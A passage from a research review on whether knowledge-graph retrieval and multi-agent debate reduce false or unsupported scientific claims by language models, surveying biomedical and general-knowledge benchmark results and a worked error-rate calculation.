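The claim about longer life is invented, and the identifier check doesn't catch it. An opponent has to notice that the path ends at a protein complex and that none of the triples concerns survival or people. This is easier with only three triples to read, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that anyone will object.

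Claims can also become stronger as agents revise them. In a smaller test with made-up data, Jha and colleagues asked models to make a cautious paragraph "more polished and compelling". The models overstated the findings or removed cautious wording in every revision without evidence rules, and in about 60% of revisions with them. In a debate, "may affect ageing" could become "lengthens human life" while the identifiers stay the same.

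The program catches the invented trial because T9 doesn't exist. The trial would be harder to catch if the agent had cited T2, which is a real identifier. Of the 34 citations that GPT-5.2 fabricated in *Paper Pilot*, 27 had a real identifier attached to the wrong author or year, so a check that only confirmed that the identifiers existed would have passed most of them. The program also has to compare the claim with the contents of the triple, and T2 contains nothing about a trial.

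The remaining claim, that metformin can inhibit mTORC1 without AMPK, is true. *Energy disruptors*, a review of cancer drugs that interfere with cells' energy supply, confirms the route through AMPK and TSC2. It also describes experiments in which metformin inhibited mTORC1 without AMPK, through proteins called Rag GTPases. A later review, *Metformin and its potential influence on cell fate decision*, lists this route and another that involves a protein called REDD1. The small graph contains neither the Rag GTPase route nor the REDD1 route, so the speaker has no evidence to cite for the claim.

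The protocol should mark this claim as unsupported rather than false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers written by AI agents, states that "Non-verification is not evidence of falsehood". The study's strict automatic checker confirmed only about half of the claims that human annotators could trace to evidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes separate labels for claims that are unsupported, contradicted by the evidence or in need of human review. With such labels, a judge could set the AMPK-independent route aside for someone to look up.

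Deleting the claim could lead the debate to a false conclusion. Every path from metformin to mTORC1 in the snapshot goes through AMPK, so the agents might cite only correct triples and still conclude that the drug can't affect mTORC1 in cells that lack AMPK.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much the protocol might help. The figures below are invented for illustration. Coverage, q, is the share of the agents' claims for which the graph contains the necessary fact. Retrieval success, r, is the share of those facts that the query finds, and u is the share of the retrieved facts that the agents use. The error rate is e1 for claims that rest on a retrieved fact and e0 for all other claims.

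```
share of false claims = q·r·u·e1 + (1 − q·r·u)·e0
```

Suppose the agents make 1,000 claims and the graph has the facts for 700 of them (q = 0.7). The query finds the facts for 560 of those claims (r = 0.8), and the agents use them for 504 (u = 0.9). If 2% of claims based on retrieved facts are false (e1 = 0.02), about 10 of the 504 are false. If 20% of claims made from memory are false (e0 = 0.20), about 99 of the other 496 are false. The total is about 109 false claims, or 10.9%, compared with 200, or 20%, from memory alone.

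If the agents retrieved and used the graph's facts perfectly, the figure would fall only to 7.4%, because the graph would still lack the facts for 300 claims and the agents would get 60 of those wrong. Lowering it further would require a more complete graph or fewer errors on the claims the graph doesn't cover.

A stricter rule would delete every claim that doesn't rest on a retrieved fact. Only 2% of the remaining claims would be false. But the rule would discard 496 claims, and about 397 of them would be true. That is about 40% of everything the agents said.

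The formula covers individual claims and leaves out the debate, which could correct some errors and spread others. It also makes the doubtful assumptions that e0 is the same for every claim and that retrieval doesn't change it.

### Where the assumptions fail

A graph is probably more likely to lack some kinds of facts than others. Curators tend to add well-studied facts first, which models can usually state correctly without a graph. *A2RAG* (2026) points out that graphs built automatically from text may omit numbers, dates and constraints, which are easy to get wrong from memory.

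Suppose that, without retrieval, agents would be wrong about 10% of the 504 claims that retrieval can help with and 30% of the other 496. The overall error rate would still be about 20%, but retrieval would now reduce it only to 15.9%, because the agents would already be right about most of the claims it can help with.

Retrieval can also raise e0 by supplying evidence that is true but doesn't answer the question. An agent that needs a fact about mTORC1 might retrieve one about mTORC2 and use it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake in *MisleadQA* by giving six open-weight models true facts about the wrong year, place or entity. The models had answered the questions correctly without any evidence, but when shown a fact that didn't apply, they switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29.3% of the time. One model was far more susceptible than the rest, and the other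 five averaged 20.6%.

When the researchers added the correct fact, the switch rate fell to 0.9%. So the danger is greatest when the graph lacks the right fact and the query returns a similar one instead. If that happened for every claim without a usable fact, and a fifth of the right answers became wrong, e0 would rise from 20% to 36%. The overall error rate would be 18.9%, barely better than with no retrieval. Retrieval would stop helping at an e0 of about 38%.

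Retrieval can make small models less accurate overall. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that retrieved passages raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters by 8.0 percentage points on questions it couldn't answer before, but lowered it by 51.2 points on questions it had always answered correctly. Overall accuracy fell by 3.0 points, even though more than 80% of the questions were ones it couldn't answer before. Passages chosen to contain the answer raised overall accuracy by only 4.2 points.

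Training can reduce the harm from irrelevant documents. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a larger model, such documents initially cut scores on factual questions by 30–40% compared with no documents. After training on examples that included irrelevant material, the drop was 10%.

Retrieval may also make a model more willing to guess. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. They suggest that having any material increases a model's confidence. The models in that study are now old, but the finding is a reason to measure e0 with retrieval on instead of assuming it stays the same.

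### Deleting claims or marking them

Experiments with strict filters show a trade-off like the one in the calculation. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answer general-knowledge questions from retrieved passages. They split the answers into claims and deleted those whose similarity to the passages scored too low. At the strictest setting, 11% to 43% of the claims remained, depending on the dataset.

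On Natural Questions, the most affected of the three datasets, the share of answers containing only supported claims rose from 65% to 89%. But that counts only answers that still had claims after filtering, and the filter removed every claim from about 83% of answers. Checking for similarity is less precise than matching an identifier, so the filter presumably removed some well-supported claims too.

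Telling a model to use only the evidence can also stop it from answering questions it would otherwise get right. When Fasolino gave Llama 3.1 8B that instruction and irrelevant passages, the model refused to answer any of the questions. With neither, it had answered 83.7% correctly. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient, sometimes by combining it with knowledge from their training and sometimes by luck.

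In the calculation, marking unsupported claims would keep all 397 true claims that deletion discards. The false claims would also remain, but about 99 of the 109 would carry a mark, so the judge would know where to look for them.

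## How far does a knowledge graph reduce false scientific claims without debate?

Studies of single models, without debate, provide measurements to compare with that calculation. Access to a knowledge graph usually makes a model more accurate on biomedical questions, with gains ranging from nothing to 44 percentage points depending on the question, the model and the search method. It is less clear whether a graph also reduces false claims in the reasoning around an answer, because most researchers score only the answer. The studies all concern biomedicine or neuroscience, so the results may not apply to fields with poorer databases.

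### Looking up recorded facts

A graph helps most clearly when a question asks for an obscure fact that a database records. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) tested this with KG-RAG in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*. KG-RAG finds the disease mentioned in a question, fetches facts about it from SPOKE and gives the most relevant ones to the model as sentences. The test had 311 true/false statements and 306 multiple-choice questions with five options each.

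Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, gave the same questions to two much newer models. Their system, MedCP, lets the model write its own queries to SPOKE. In both studies, the models also answered using only what they had learned in training.

| Model | Multiple choice, memory | Multiple choice, graph | True/false, memory | True/false, graph |
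|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 31% | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.2% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

With the graph, every model did better on the multiple-choice questions. On the true/false statements, the three older models gained 5 to 8 points and the two newer ones gained nothing.

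In each multiple-choice question, the model is given two diseases and must pick which of five genes is associated with both. One question paired opiate dependence with small-cell lung cancer. Answering from memory, both of the newer models chose RBFOX1, a gene widely studied in psychiatric disorders and substance use. GPT-5.5 found the correct answer, ADGRV1, by querying SPOKE.

Soman and colleagues took their questions from databases other than SPOKE, which is fairer than testing a graph on its own contents. But SPOKE combines more than 40 databases, so it probably contains some of the same associations as the question sources.

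Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, tested BTE-RAG, a system that queries 61 biomedical sources through one interface, so nobody has to merge them into a single graph first. The main test has 798 questions about which gene matters most to how a given drug treats a given disease. The researchers supplied the correct database entries for the drugs and diseases, which removed one of the steps where a search can go wrong. With retrieval, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.8%, and GPT-4o's rose from 69.8% to 78.6%. On a separate benchmark about genes and diseases, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 33% to 77%, and GPT-4o's rose from 56% to 80%.

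Joy and Su found no systematic improvement from retrieval when they asked which drug treats a disease by acting on a particular biological process. Most of the cases where retrieval made GPT-4o mini's answers worse involved either gaps in the sources or useful facts lost among many less specific ones. The scoring may miss some good answers to the drug questions, because the answer key has one drug per question and several drugs may act on the same process.

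A poor search can produce worse answers than no search. Joy and Su compared their system with GeneGPT, which looks up genes through the web services of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. GeneGPT scored between 37% and 45% on the 798 gene questions, lower than either model scored without searching.

Bellucci and colleagues also gave their two models 100 research tasks on hospital records, in ten tiers of difficulty. An easy task was to count the patients who had received a statin in the past year. A harder one was to find diseases biologically related to multiple sclerosis and rank them by how often the hospital diagnosed them. Each model did the tasks once with the records alone and once with SPOKE as well. Two experts scored each result from 0 to 2. Adding the graph raised GPT-5.5's mean score from 1.05 to 1.27 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.84 to 1.02.

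The graph helped Claude Opus 4.8 mainly on the easier half of the tasks, where its score rose from 1.19 to 1.54. On the harder half, where one would expect the graph to matter most because the tasks need more biology, it scored 0.48 without the graph and 0.49 with it. GPT-5.5 improved on both halves, but the improvement on the harder half was not statistically significant. Many of the failures came from mistakes in handling the records, such as getting the timing of events wrong, which a graph of biomedical facts can't fix.

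Claude Opus 4.8 even improved on tasks that the researchers had classed as needing only the records. Facts from SPOKE can't easily explain that, so some of the measured gain may have come from the model approaching the tasks differently.

### Predicting relations the graph doesn't contain

Scientists often want to know something that no database records yet. *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) simulates this situation by deleting relations from PubTator3, a graph of relations extracted from biomedical papers, and asking models to predict them. Each of the 300 questions names two entities, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model has to decide whether the relation between them is "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation". Each answer is correct for 100 questions.

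The models worked under four conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step first (chain of thought), reasoning with PubMed abstracts, and using the researchers' system, KG-CoI. KG-CoI finds paths between the two entities, uses them to choose search terms for PubMed, and gives the model both the paths and the abstracts. GPT-4o scored 73.3% when answering directly, 74.3% with chain of thought, 75.7% with PubMed abstracts and 86.0% with KG-CoI.

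KG-CoI also searches the literature, so the best estimate of the graph's contribution comes from testing the system without the graph. Scores then fell by 11.3 points for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-4o mini, 6.0 for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the models may have remembered some of the deleted relations from their training data. The researchers chose which relations to delete by moving through the graph along those that the most papers supported, so the deleted relations were likely to be well known.

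The same group fixed this problem in a later benchmark, TruthHypo, by dividing PubTator3 by date (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*). The models could use relations and papers from before 2023, and the questions covered relations that first appeared in the literature in 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended. Each new relation had to appear in more than one paper. The benchmark has 2,024 questions, including some about pairs with no known relation.

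| Model | Link F1, memory | Link F1, graph | Accuracy, memory | Accuracy, graph | Accuracy, graph and papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 43.2% | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 52.0% | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.79 | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.82 | 61.8% | 62.2% | 67.0% |

Link F1 measures how well a model detects that two entities are related, and accuracy measures whether it names the right relation. The graph improved link F1 in all four models, but it improved accuracy noticeably only in Llama-3.1-70B. This is probably because a path between two entities is a good sign that they are related, but often doesn't show whether one stimulates or inhibits the other. GPT-4o needed papers as well as the graph to improve noticeably in accuracy.

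These scores are modest. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 41%, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B. TruthHypo is also a more realistic test than KG-CoI's, and the graph alone barely improved GPT-4o's score on it.

### Counting unsupported claims

A model can reach the right answer through false reasoning, so both projects also checked the reasoning. In KG-CoI, a program picks out the biological entities in each step and looks for triples that link two of them directly. GPT-4o mini then judges whether any of those triples supports the step. Xiong and colleagues call the result "confidence":

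```
confidence = steps supported by a triple / all steps
```

Suppose a model restates the three triples in the small metformin graph and then concludes that metformin inhibits mTORC1. The conclusion is a reasonable inference, but it has no matching triple, so only three of the four steps match and the confidence is 75%. Any step without a matching triple lowers the confidence, but only some of these steps are hallucinations.

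Compared with chain of thought, KG-CoI raised confidence by an average of 3.3 points across the four models. GPT-4o's confidence rose from 34.4% to 44.2%. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 35.2% to 30.8%, even though its answers became more accurate. The average gain is also weak evidence because the checker, GPT-4o mini, is unreliable. On a sample of 100 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 74% and 72% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

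The 2025 project has a better checker, KnowHD. It splits a model's reasoning into small claims and tests each against the graph, the older papers or both. The share of claims that the evidence supports is the "groundedness" score. Here are GPT-4o mini's scores on the questions about chemicals and genes:

| Source of the check | Answers from memory | Answers with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 44.8% | 49.9% |
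| Papers | 67.3% | 51.1% |
| Graph and papers | 74.5% | 73.0% |

The graph seems to have reduced unsupported claims when they were checked against the graph alone, but to have increased them a lot when they were checked against papers alone. The model presumably made claims that resembled the triples it had just read, and these are easier to confirm in a graph than in an abstract. When claims were checked against both sources, the fairest comparison, the graph made almost no difference. On the other two types of question, the combined score rose by 0.9 and 3.5 points with the graph. Giving the model papers instead raised the combined score by 6 to 9 points on all three types.

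This may be the most direct test of whether a graph reduces unsupported claims in scientific reasoning, and the effect is small. But it covers only one fairly weak model from 2024, and a language model did the checking.

Groundedness is more useful for choosing between hypotheses. With access to the graph and papers, GPT-4o mini was right on 61.0% of the questions about chemicals and genes, and on 72.8% of those where its groundedness score was above 80%. The researchers then had it generate five hypotheses for every question in the benchmark and kept the one with the highest score, which gave an accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 59.9% for a single answer. But a majority vote among five answers from memory reached 61.9%, so most of that gain may be possible without retrieval.

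Human judgments are consistent with this. Xiong and colleagues showed two experts 54 pairs of open-ended hypotheses, with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded in each pair. The experts picked the well-grounded hypothesis as more likely to be true 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody had tested the hypotheses, so the experts were judging plausibility.

### The November 2026 benchmark

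In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) report hallucination rates directly. They wrote 150 questions about five graphs covering drugs, genes, brain regions and mental processes, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any claim not in the graphs. When the models answered from memory, the rate was 7% for GPT-5.1, 15% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, 18% for Qwen, 22% for Llama 3 and 30% for BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text.

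The paper states that grounding reduced hallucination in every model, but it gives no hallucination rates with the graph, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. On questions that require several steps through the graphs, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 80% to 88% with grounding, while Llama 3 and Qwen stayed at 55% and 54%. On the 30 hardest questions, Llama 3 and Qwen did slightly worse with the graphs than without them.

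The design favours grounding. The researchers got the correct answers by querying the same five graphs, so the graphs contained every answer. In the grounded condition, the model writes a query and takes its answer from the results. Even a wrong answer will therefore rarely contain a claim that is missing from the graphs.

About 89% of BioGPT's queries were valid, but only 63% returned the same results as the researchers' queries, so about a quarter ran normally and returned the wrong facts. An answer based on those facts would be wrong, but it wouldn't count as a hallucination. The count would also include true claims made from memory if the graphs lacked them.

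### Drafting triples first and checking them afterwards

A model can also draft claims before retrieving anything. In *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes triples from memory that might help answer a medical question. A checker reviews each triple, the model revises the ones it rejects, and the final answer is based on those that pass. For example, the model might draft (metformin, inhibits, AMPK) and, after the checker rejects it, change "inhibits" to "activates".

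The checker is a language model trained to predict missing links in a knowledge graph. It can therefore accept a true triple that the graph lacks, which is useful because every graph is incomplete. But the checker is predicting that such a triple is true, so it could also accept a plausible falsehood. The method also depends on the drafting model producing the right triples. If that model has never learned that TSC2 connects AMPK to mTORC1, it may not draft anything for the checker to confirm.

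*KGARevion*, a summary by Harvard's Zitnik Lab, which built the system, reports accuracy gains of 5.2% on established medical benchmarks and 10.4% on three new question sets. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show how many false triples the checker accepted.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Results are mixed on whether stronger models gain less from a graph. Joy and Su found that retrieval added 24.8 points to GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the gene questions but only 8.8 to GPT-4o's. In KG-CoI, however, the graph contributed about twice as much to GPT-4o as to the smallest Llama model, and in the November 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.1 gained more on the multi-step questions than any of the weaker models. Stronger models may need a graph less because they remember more, but they are also better at writing queries and using what they find.

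The longest comparison uses multiple-choice questions about genes and diseases. The graph removed about 19% of GPT-4's errors, 36% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 61% of GPT-5.5's. The newer models used a better search method, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that graphs are becoming useless. On the easier true/false statements, the graph no longer helped by 2026.

Whether grounding helps may depend more on what a model already knows than on its general ability. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) tested a range of models on PrimeKG. Grounding did not help with public data, which the models had probably seen in training, but helped substantially with information from outside it. The paper comes from the company that makes the database it tested, though a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the negative result.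 Similarly, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that document retrieval produced only small, inconsistent gains in five open-weight models answering biomedical questions.

The benefit also depends on which graph a model uses. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) tested three graphs on specific areas of health. Large models mostly gained little or got worse, and small models benefited only from the graph on Alzheimer's disease. On harder questions that required several steps, combining the three graphs raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.46 to 0.57, while the score of Anthropic's Haiku rose only from 0.61 to 0.63.

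Retrieval also spoils some answers that were right, and this costs a strong model more because it has more right answers to lose. Let *a* be the model's accuracy from memory, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the graph corrects, and *b* the share of its right answers that the graph spoils. The graph raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

```
(1 − a)·f > a·b,   or equivalently   a < f / (f + b)
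```

On the multiple-choice questions, SPOKE corrected 60 of GPT-5.5's 76 wrong answers but made 14 of its 230 right answers wrong. At those rates, the graph would stop helping once the model's accuracy without it reached about 93%. For Claude Opus 4.8, SPOKE corrected 37 of 59 wrong answers and made 16 of 247 right answers wrong, which puts the limit at about 91%. Joy and Su's counts for the 798 gene questions give a limit of about 85% for both of their models.

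The rates would differ for other questions, so these limits are rough. But both newer models scored at least 90% on the true/false statements from memory, and the graph didn't help them there. A system could avoid some of the damage by consulting the graph only when the model is unsure, if the model can tell when it is unsure.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. AA-Omniscience shows that those models still guess at many facts they don't know, so a graph would probably still help them with obscure questions and with findings newer than their training data. For well-known facts, a graph may now be more useful for recording where a claim came from than for making the answer more accurate.

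### Claims that match the graph but still mislead

A claim can match a triple exactly but be irrelevant to the question. In answering a question about tumours, for example, KG-CoI's confidence score would still count "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" as a supported step. An agent could raise its score by adding such statements without making its conclusion more reliable.

Overstated claims are harder to spot. One KG-CoI question concerns carbon tetrachloride, a chemical that damages the liver, and the gene SLC17A5. The retrieved facts include (carbon tetrachloride, causes, liver failure) and (liver failure, is associated with, SLC17A5). Llama-3.1-8B repeated these links and answered, correctly, that the chemical stimulates the gene. Xiong and colleagues present the case as an example of reduced hallucination. But the association with liver failure would fit just as well if the chemical suppressed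 the gene. The model inferred a direction of effect from an association, which is confabulation by the definition used here, even though the answer was correct.

KnowHD's results suggest that supported steps often lead to an unsupported conclusion. Even when the evidence supported more than 80% of GPT-4o mini's claims about a chemical and a gene, about 27% of its hypotheses named the wrong relation between the two.

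The answer keys also have limits. SPOKE's link between ADGRV1 and opiate dependence comes from a catalogue of genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a condition, so the link is only statistical. A model that picks ADGRV1 gets credit for matching the database, and would get the same credit if the entry were wrong. The multiple-choice test would also give it full marks if it went on to write that ADGRV1 causes addiction.

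## Does retrieving evidence first make a debate more accurate?

Retrieving search results first made debates on general-knowledge questions about eight percentage points more accurate, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. There is less evidence for scientific tasks. Some researchers who combine retrieval with debate on these tasks rate how good a proposal looks rather than whether its claims are true.

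Separating the effect of retrieval from the effect of debate takes four conditions: one agent answering from memory, one agent with retrieved evidence, a debate from memory, and a debate with retrieved evidence. A researcher who compares only the first and last can't tell whether the debate helped, because the whole gain may come from retrieval.

### A debate over search results

In *Learning to Break*, Wang and colleagues ran an early test with all four conditions, using a system they call MADKE. The paper dates from 2023 and was revised in 2024, so its models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, are long out of date.

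MADKE searches Wikipedia and Google once for each question and puts five results from each into a shared pool. Before every turn, each of the two debaters selects up to three items from the pool or reports that it found nothing useful. The debaters answer separately in the first round, then read each other's latest answers before replying in later rounds. The debate lasts at most three rounds, and a judge model ends it earlier if the answers match. Another model then writes the final answer. Nothing is added to the pool after the debate starts, which *Tool-MAD* (2026) criticises because an argument can move on to points the first search did not cover.

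One debate was about which band had more members, Letters to Cleo or Screaming Trees. The first debater found nothing decisive in the pool and answered from memory that Screaming Trees had five members and Letters to Cleo four. The second picked out items listing six members for Letters to Cleo and four for Screaming Trees. In the next round, the first debater went back to the same pool, found the Letters to Cleo line-up it had missed, and changed its answer. It had seen both that item and the other debater's answer before replying, so it isn't clear which persuaded it.

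Wang and colleagues tested MADKE on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Two ask for single facts, two require several steps of reasoning, and the fifth, FEVER, asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. With Qwen1.5-72B, adding the pool of retrieved evidence to the debate raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points. Wikipedia alone added 2.7 points and Google alone added 6.8. Wang and colleagues explain that the Wikipedia passages were often on topic but didn't contain the answer, while Google ranks and filters its results. Some of the questions are published trivia, so Google may also have returned pages that repeat a question and its answer.

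The accuracy shown below for each of the four conditions is the average of their results over the five datasets. The single agent working from memory reasons step by step, as the debaters do.

| Model | One agent, memory | One agent, retrieval | Debate, memory | Debate, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 45.0% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 61.8% |
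| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.7% | 59.6% | 57.3% | 65.6% |

(The debates from memory follow Du and colleagues' procedure, which differs a little from MADKE without its pool. The figure for GPT-3.5 with retrieval may also be too low. On one dataset it has exactly the same score as Qwen1.5-32B, 43.6%, even though its answers overlapped far more with the correct ones, which suggests a copying error.)

For Qwen1.5-72B, retrieval alone added about 2 points and debate alone added nothing, but the two together added 8. In the other two models, the combined gain was also larger than the sum of the separate gains. These results could mean that debate helps agents make better use of evidence.

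However, much of the gain might come from selecting evidence, which a single agent could also do, rather than from debate. The single agent had to read all ten search results, while the debaters chose three at most. When Wang and colleagues switched off this selection step, the debates became less accurate, especially on questions that need several steps, for which many of the results were irrelevant. They did not test a single agent that chose its own three items.

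### How often debaters agree on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also recorded how often the debaters ended in agreement and how often they agreed on the right answer. The difference between the two is the share of debates that ended in agreement on a wrong answer:

```
wrong agreement = all agreement − agreement on the right answer
```

For Qwen1.5-72B on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, the rate of wrong agreement was 44.2% (97.8% − 53.6%) without retrieval and 34.6% (95.8% − 61.2%) with it. Across all five datasets, the average fell from 40.7% to 31.3%. Retrieval therefore reduced the number of cases in which copies of a model persuade each other of a false answer or start with the same one, but most remained. When the two debaters agreed on a HotpotQA answer after reading the evidence, they were still wrong 36% of the time.

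The quality of the evidence mattered a great deal. When the pool contained only Wikipedia, wrong agreement on HotpotQA was 43.4%, almost the same as with no pool.

GPT-3.5 improved much less, from an average of 20.3% to 19.5%. On FEVER, retrieval raised the share of its debates that ended in agreement from 44.2% to 79.4%. The share that ended in agreement on a wrong answer also rose, from 13.0% to 18.2%. However, the share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong fell from 29% to 23%, so agreement became a better sign of a right answer.

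Adding more debaters did not help. In further tests with GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues found that agents drifted towards the most common answer. Batra and colleagues later found much the same in debates without retrieval.

### When a single agent with a search engine is enough

On FEVER, plain retrieval beat MADKE with two of the three models. GPT-3.5 scored 64.6% with plain retrieval and 61.2% with MADKE, and Qwen1.5-32B scored 66.4% with plain retrieval and 64.6% with MADKE. Only Qwen1.5-72B did better with MADKE, at 68.6% compared with 66.8%. These gaps are small, at 9 to 17 questions out of 500. A single passage is often enough to settle a FEVER claim, so debate may add little.

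Fact-checking results from *MAD-Fact* are similarly mixed. Its debating agents can search, and the paper compares them with SAFE, an earlier system that searches without debating. The debating agents were better at spotting false claims on three datasets, with F1 scores 0.05 to 0.13 higher. The two systems tied at 0.67 on a fourth, and SAFE scored higher on a fifth, 0.74 to 0.67.

Model size also affected the result in MADKE. Retrieval brought no notable gain to debates among Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models were better at filtering out irrelevant results. That fits the finding in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that retrieved passages led a small model to get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Newer models may be able to benefit from retrieval at smaller sizes, though.

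### Medical exam questions

The MADKE test closest to science used 595 multiple-choice medical questions. For this test, Wang and colleagues replaced Google with a collection of medical textbooks. Both models scored lowest with retrieval only and highest with retrieval and debate combined. GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% without retrieval or debate, 54.5% with retrieval only, 62.2% with debate only and 69.7% with both. The corresponding scores for Qwen1.5-72B were 65.9%, 52.4%, 67.1% and 70.9%.

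Plain retrieval therefore lowered GPT-3.5's score by 11 points, while a debate with retrieval scored 7.5 points higher than one without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy search results. A debater could ignore the textbooks when they didn't help, and its opponent might have picked a better passage. But the single agent here had neither a selection step nor an opponent, so the comparison can't show which of the two protected the debaters.

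The advantage over a single agent also depends on how that agent answers. GPT-3.5 scored 68.1% when it reasoned step by step from memory, only 1.6 points below MADKE. That gap is about 10 questions, small enough to be chance. Using a stronger model helped far more, with GPT-4 scoring 86.1% without retrieval or debate.

As with the multiple-choice questions about genes, a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was free of invented claims.

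### Proposing battery designs from frozen abstracts

Scientific proposals rarely have a known correct answer, which makes debates about them harder to score. Oh and colleagues tried to address this difficulty with their Multi-Persona Debate System. They turned each of 30 published papers on battery materials into a design problem. For each problem, they stored up to 500 abstracts per search, with a cutoff one year before the paper's publication year, which excluded the paper itself.

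Two agents debate each problem for three rounds, one focusing on the material and the other on how to manufacture it. Each agent has its own stored abstracts, and the system derives the agent's persona (its expertise and priorities) from them. A program checks the identifiers that an agent cites against that agent's abstracts. A moderator then combines the proposals into one design and must use evidence from both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro is used for every role.

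Oh and colleagues compared five versions of the system on the 30 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the final designs, without being told which version had produced them.

| Stored abstracts | Personas | Debate | Mean score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 8.93 |
| Yes | No | No | 6.90 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 12.67 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.27 |

Abstracts alone lowered the score by about 2 points. Adding a debate raised it by nearly 6, and adding personas to the debate raised it by another 0.6. Because every debate included abstracts, the experiment can't show whether the abstracts helped or hurt the debate's score.

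The judge scored the quality of each hypothesis, not how much of it was hallucinated. It gave up to five points each for novelty, an original mechanism, a new way of handling trade-offs, and the integration of different perspectives. An accurate summary of the abstracts would score badly, and Oh and colleagues describe the evidence-only answers as closer to literature reviews. A made-up mechanism could earn full marks for originality. The scale also favors debate, because an answer that reflects only one perspective gets zero for integration, and a debate between two specialists automatically supplies a second. The debating versions also had several rounds to revise their designs, while the others answered in one pass.

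A claim can pass the identifier check even when the cited source doesn't support it, as in the metformin example. Oh and colleagues did not report how often the cited abstracts supported the claims.

They also compared two designs in detail with the original papers. One paper described a sodium-ion battery anode made by spray-drying tiny spheres of molybdenum and nickel compounds with empty pockets inside. The system proposed a similar design, spray-dried porous spheres reinforced with graphene. But the question had already specified microspheres of these compounds and asked for a process that would scale up. The paper dates from 2017, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could also have learned about it in training. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the date cutoff restricts only what the system retrieves, not what the model learned in training.

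### Research ideas with and without the literature

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did test a debate with its retrieval removed in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. Their system, InsightAgents, builds a graph of related papers on a language-technology research topic and distils three "insights" from it, each describing how a line of work has developed and what it has left unsolved. Three agents each start with one insight and the findings behind it. They agree on a problem, then develop a research proposal while a critic looks for weaknesses. All the agents run on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than MADKE's.

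In the version without retrieval, the model wrote the three insights and their supporting findings from memory, in the same format. This version scored 49.5 against the full system, where 50 would be a tie. Another version had the literature but no debate, and one agent drafted, reviewed and revised the proposal. It scored 33.0.

The debate made proposals much more appealing to the judges, but the retrieved literature made almost no difference. This may be because of how the proposals were scored. The judges rated novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and did not check whether the findings behind a proposal were real. Some findings written from memory could be invented, and a proposal built on them could still look as good as one built on real papers. Ratings of this kind can miss the benefit of retrieval completely, so a researcher who wants fewer false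 claims has to measure them directly.

### A knowledge graph in a debate about drugs

*RareAgent* comes closest to a debate grounded in a biomedical knowledge graph. An agent called Explorer ranks possible treatments for a rare disease, using a scoring model trained on the graph's relations and descriptions of its entities. Two other agents, Proponent and Skeptic, then argue over each candidate, and a supervising agent scores it. The debating agents run on GPT-4o mini.

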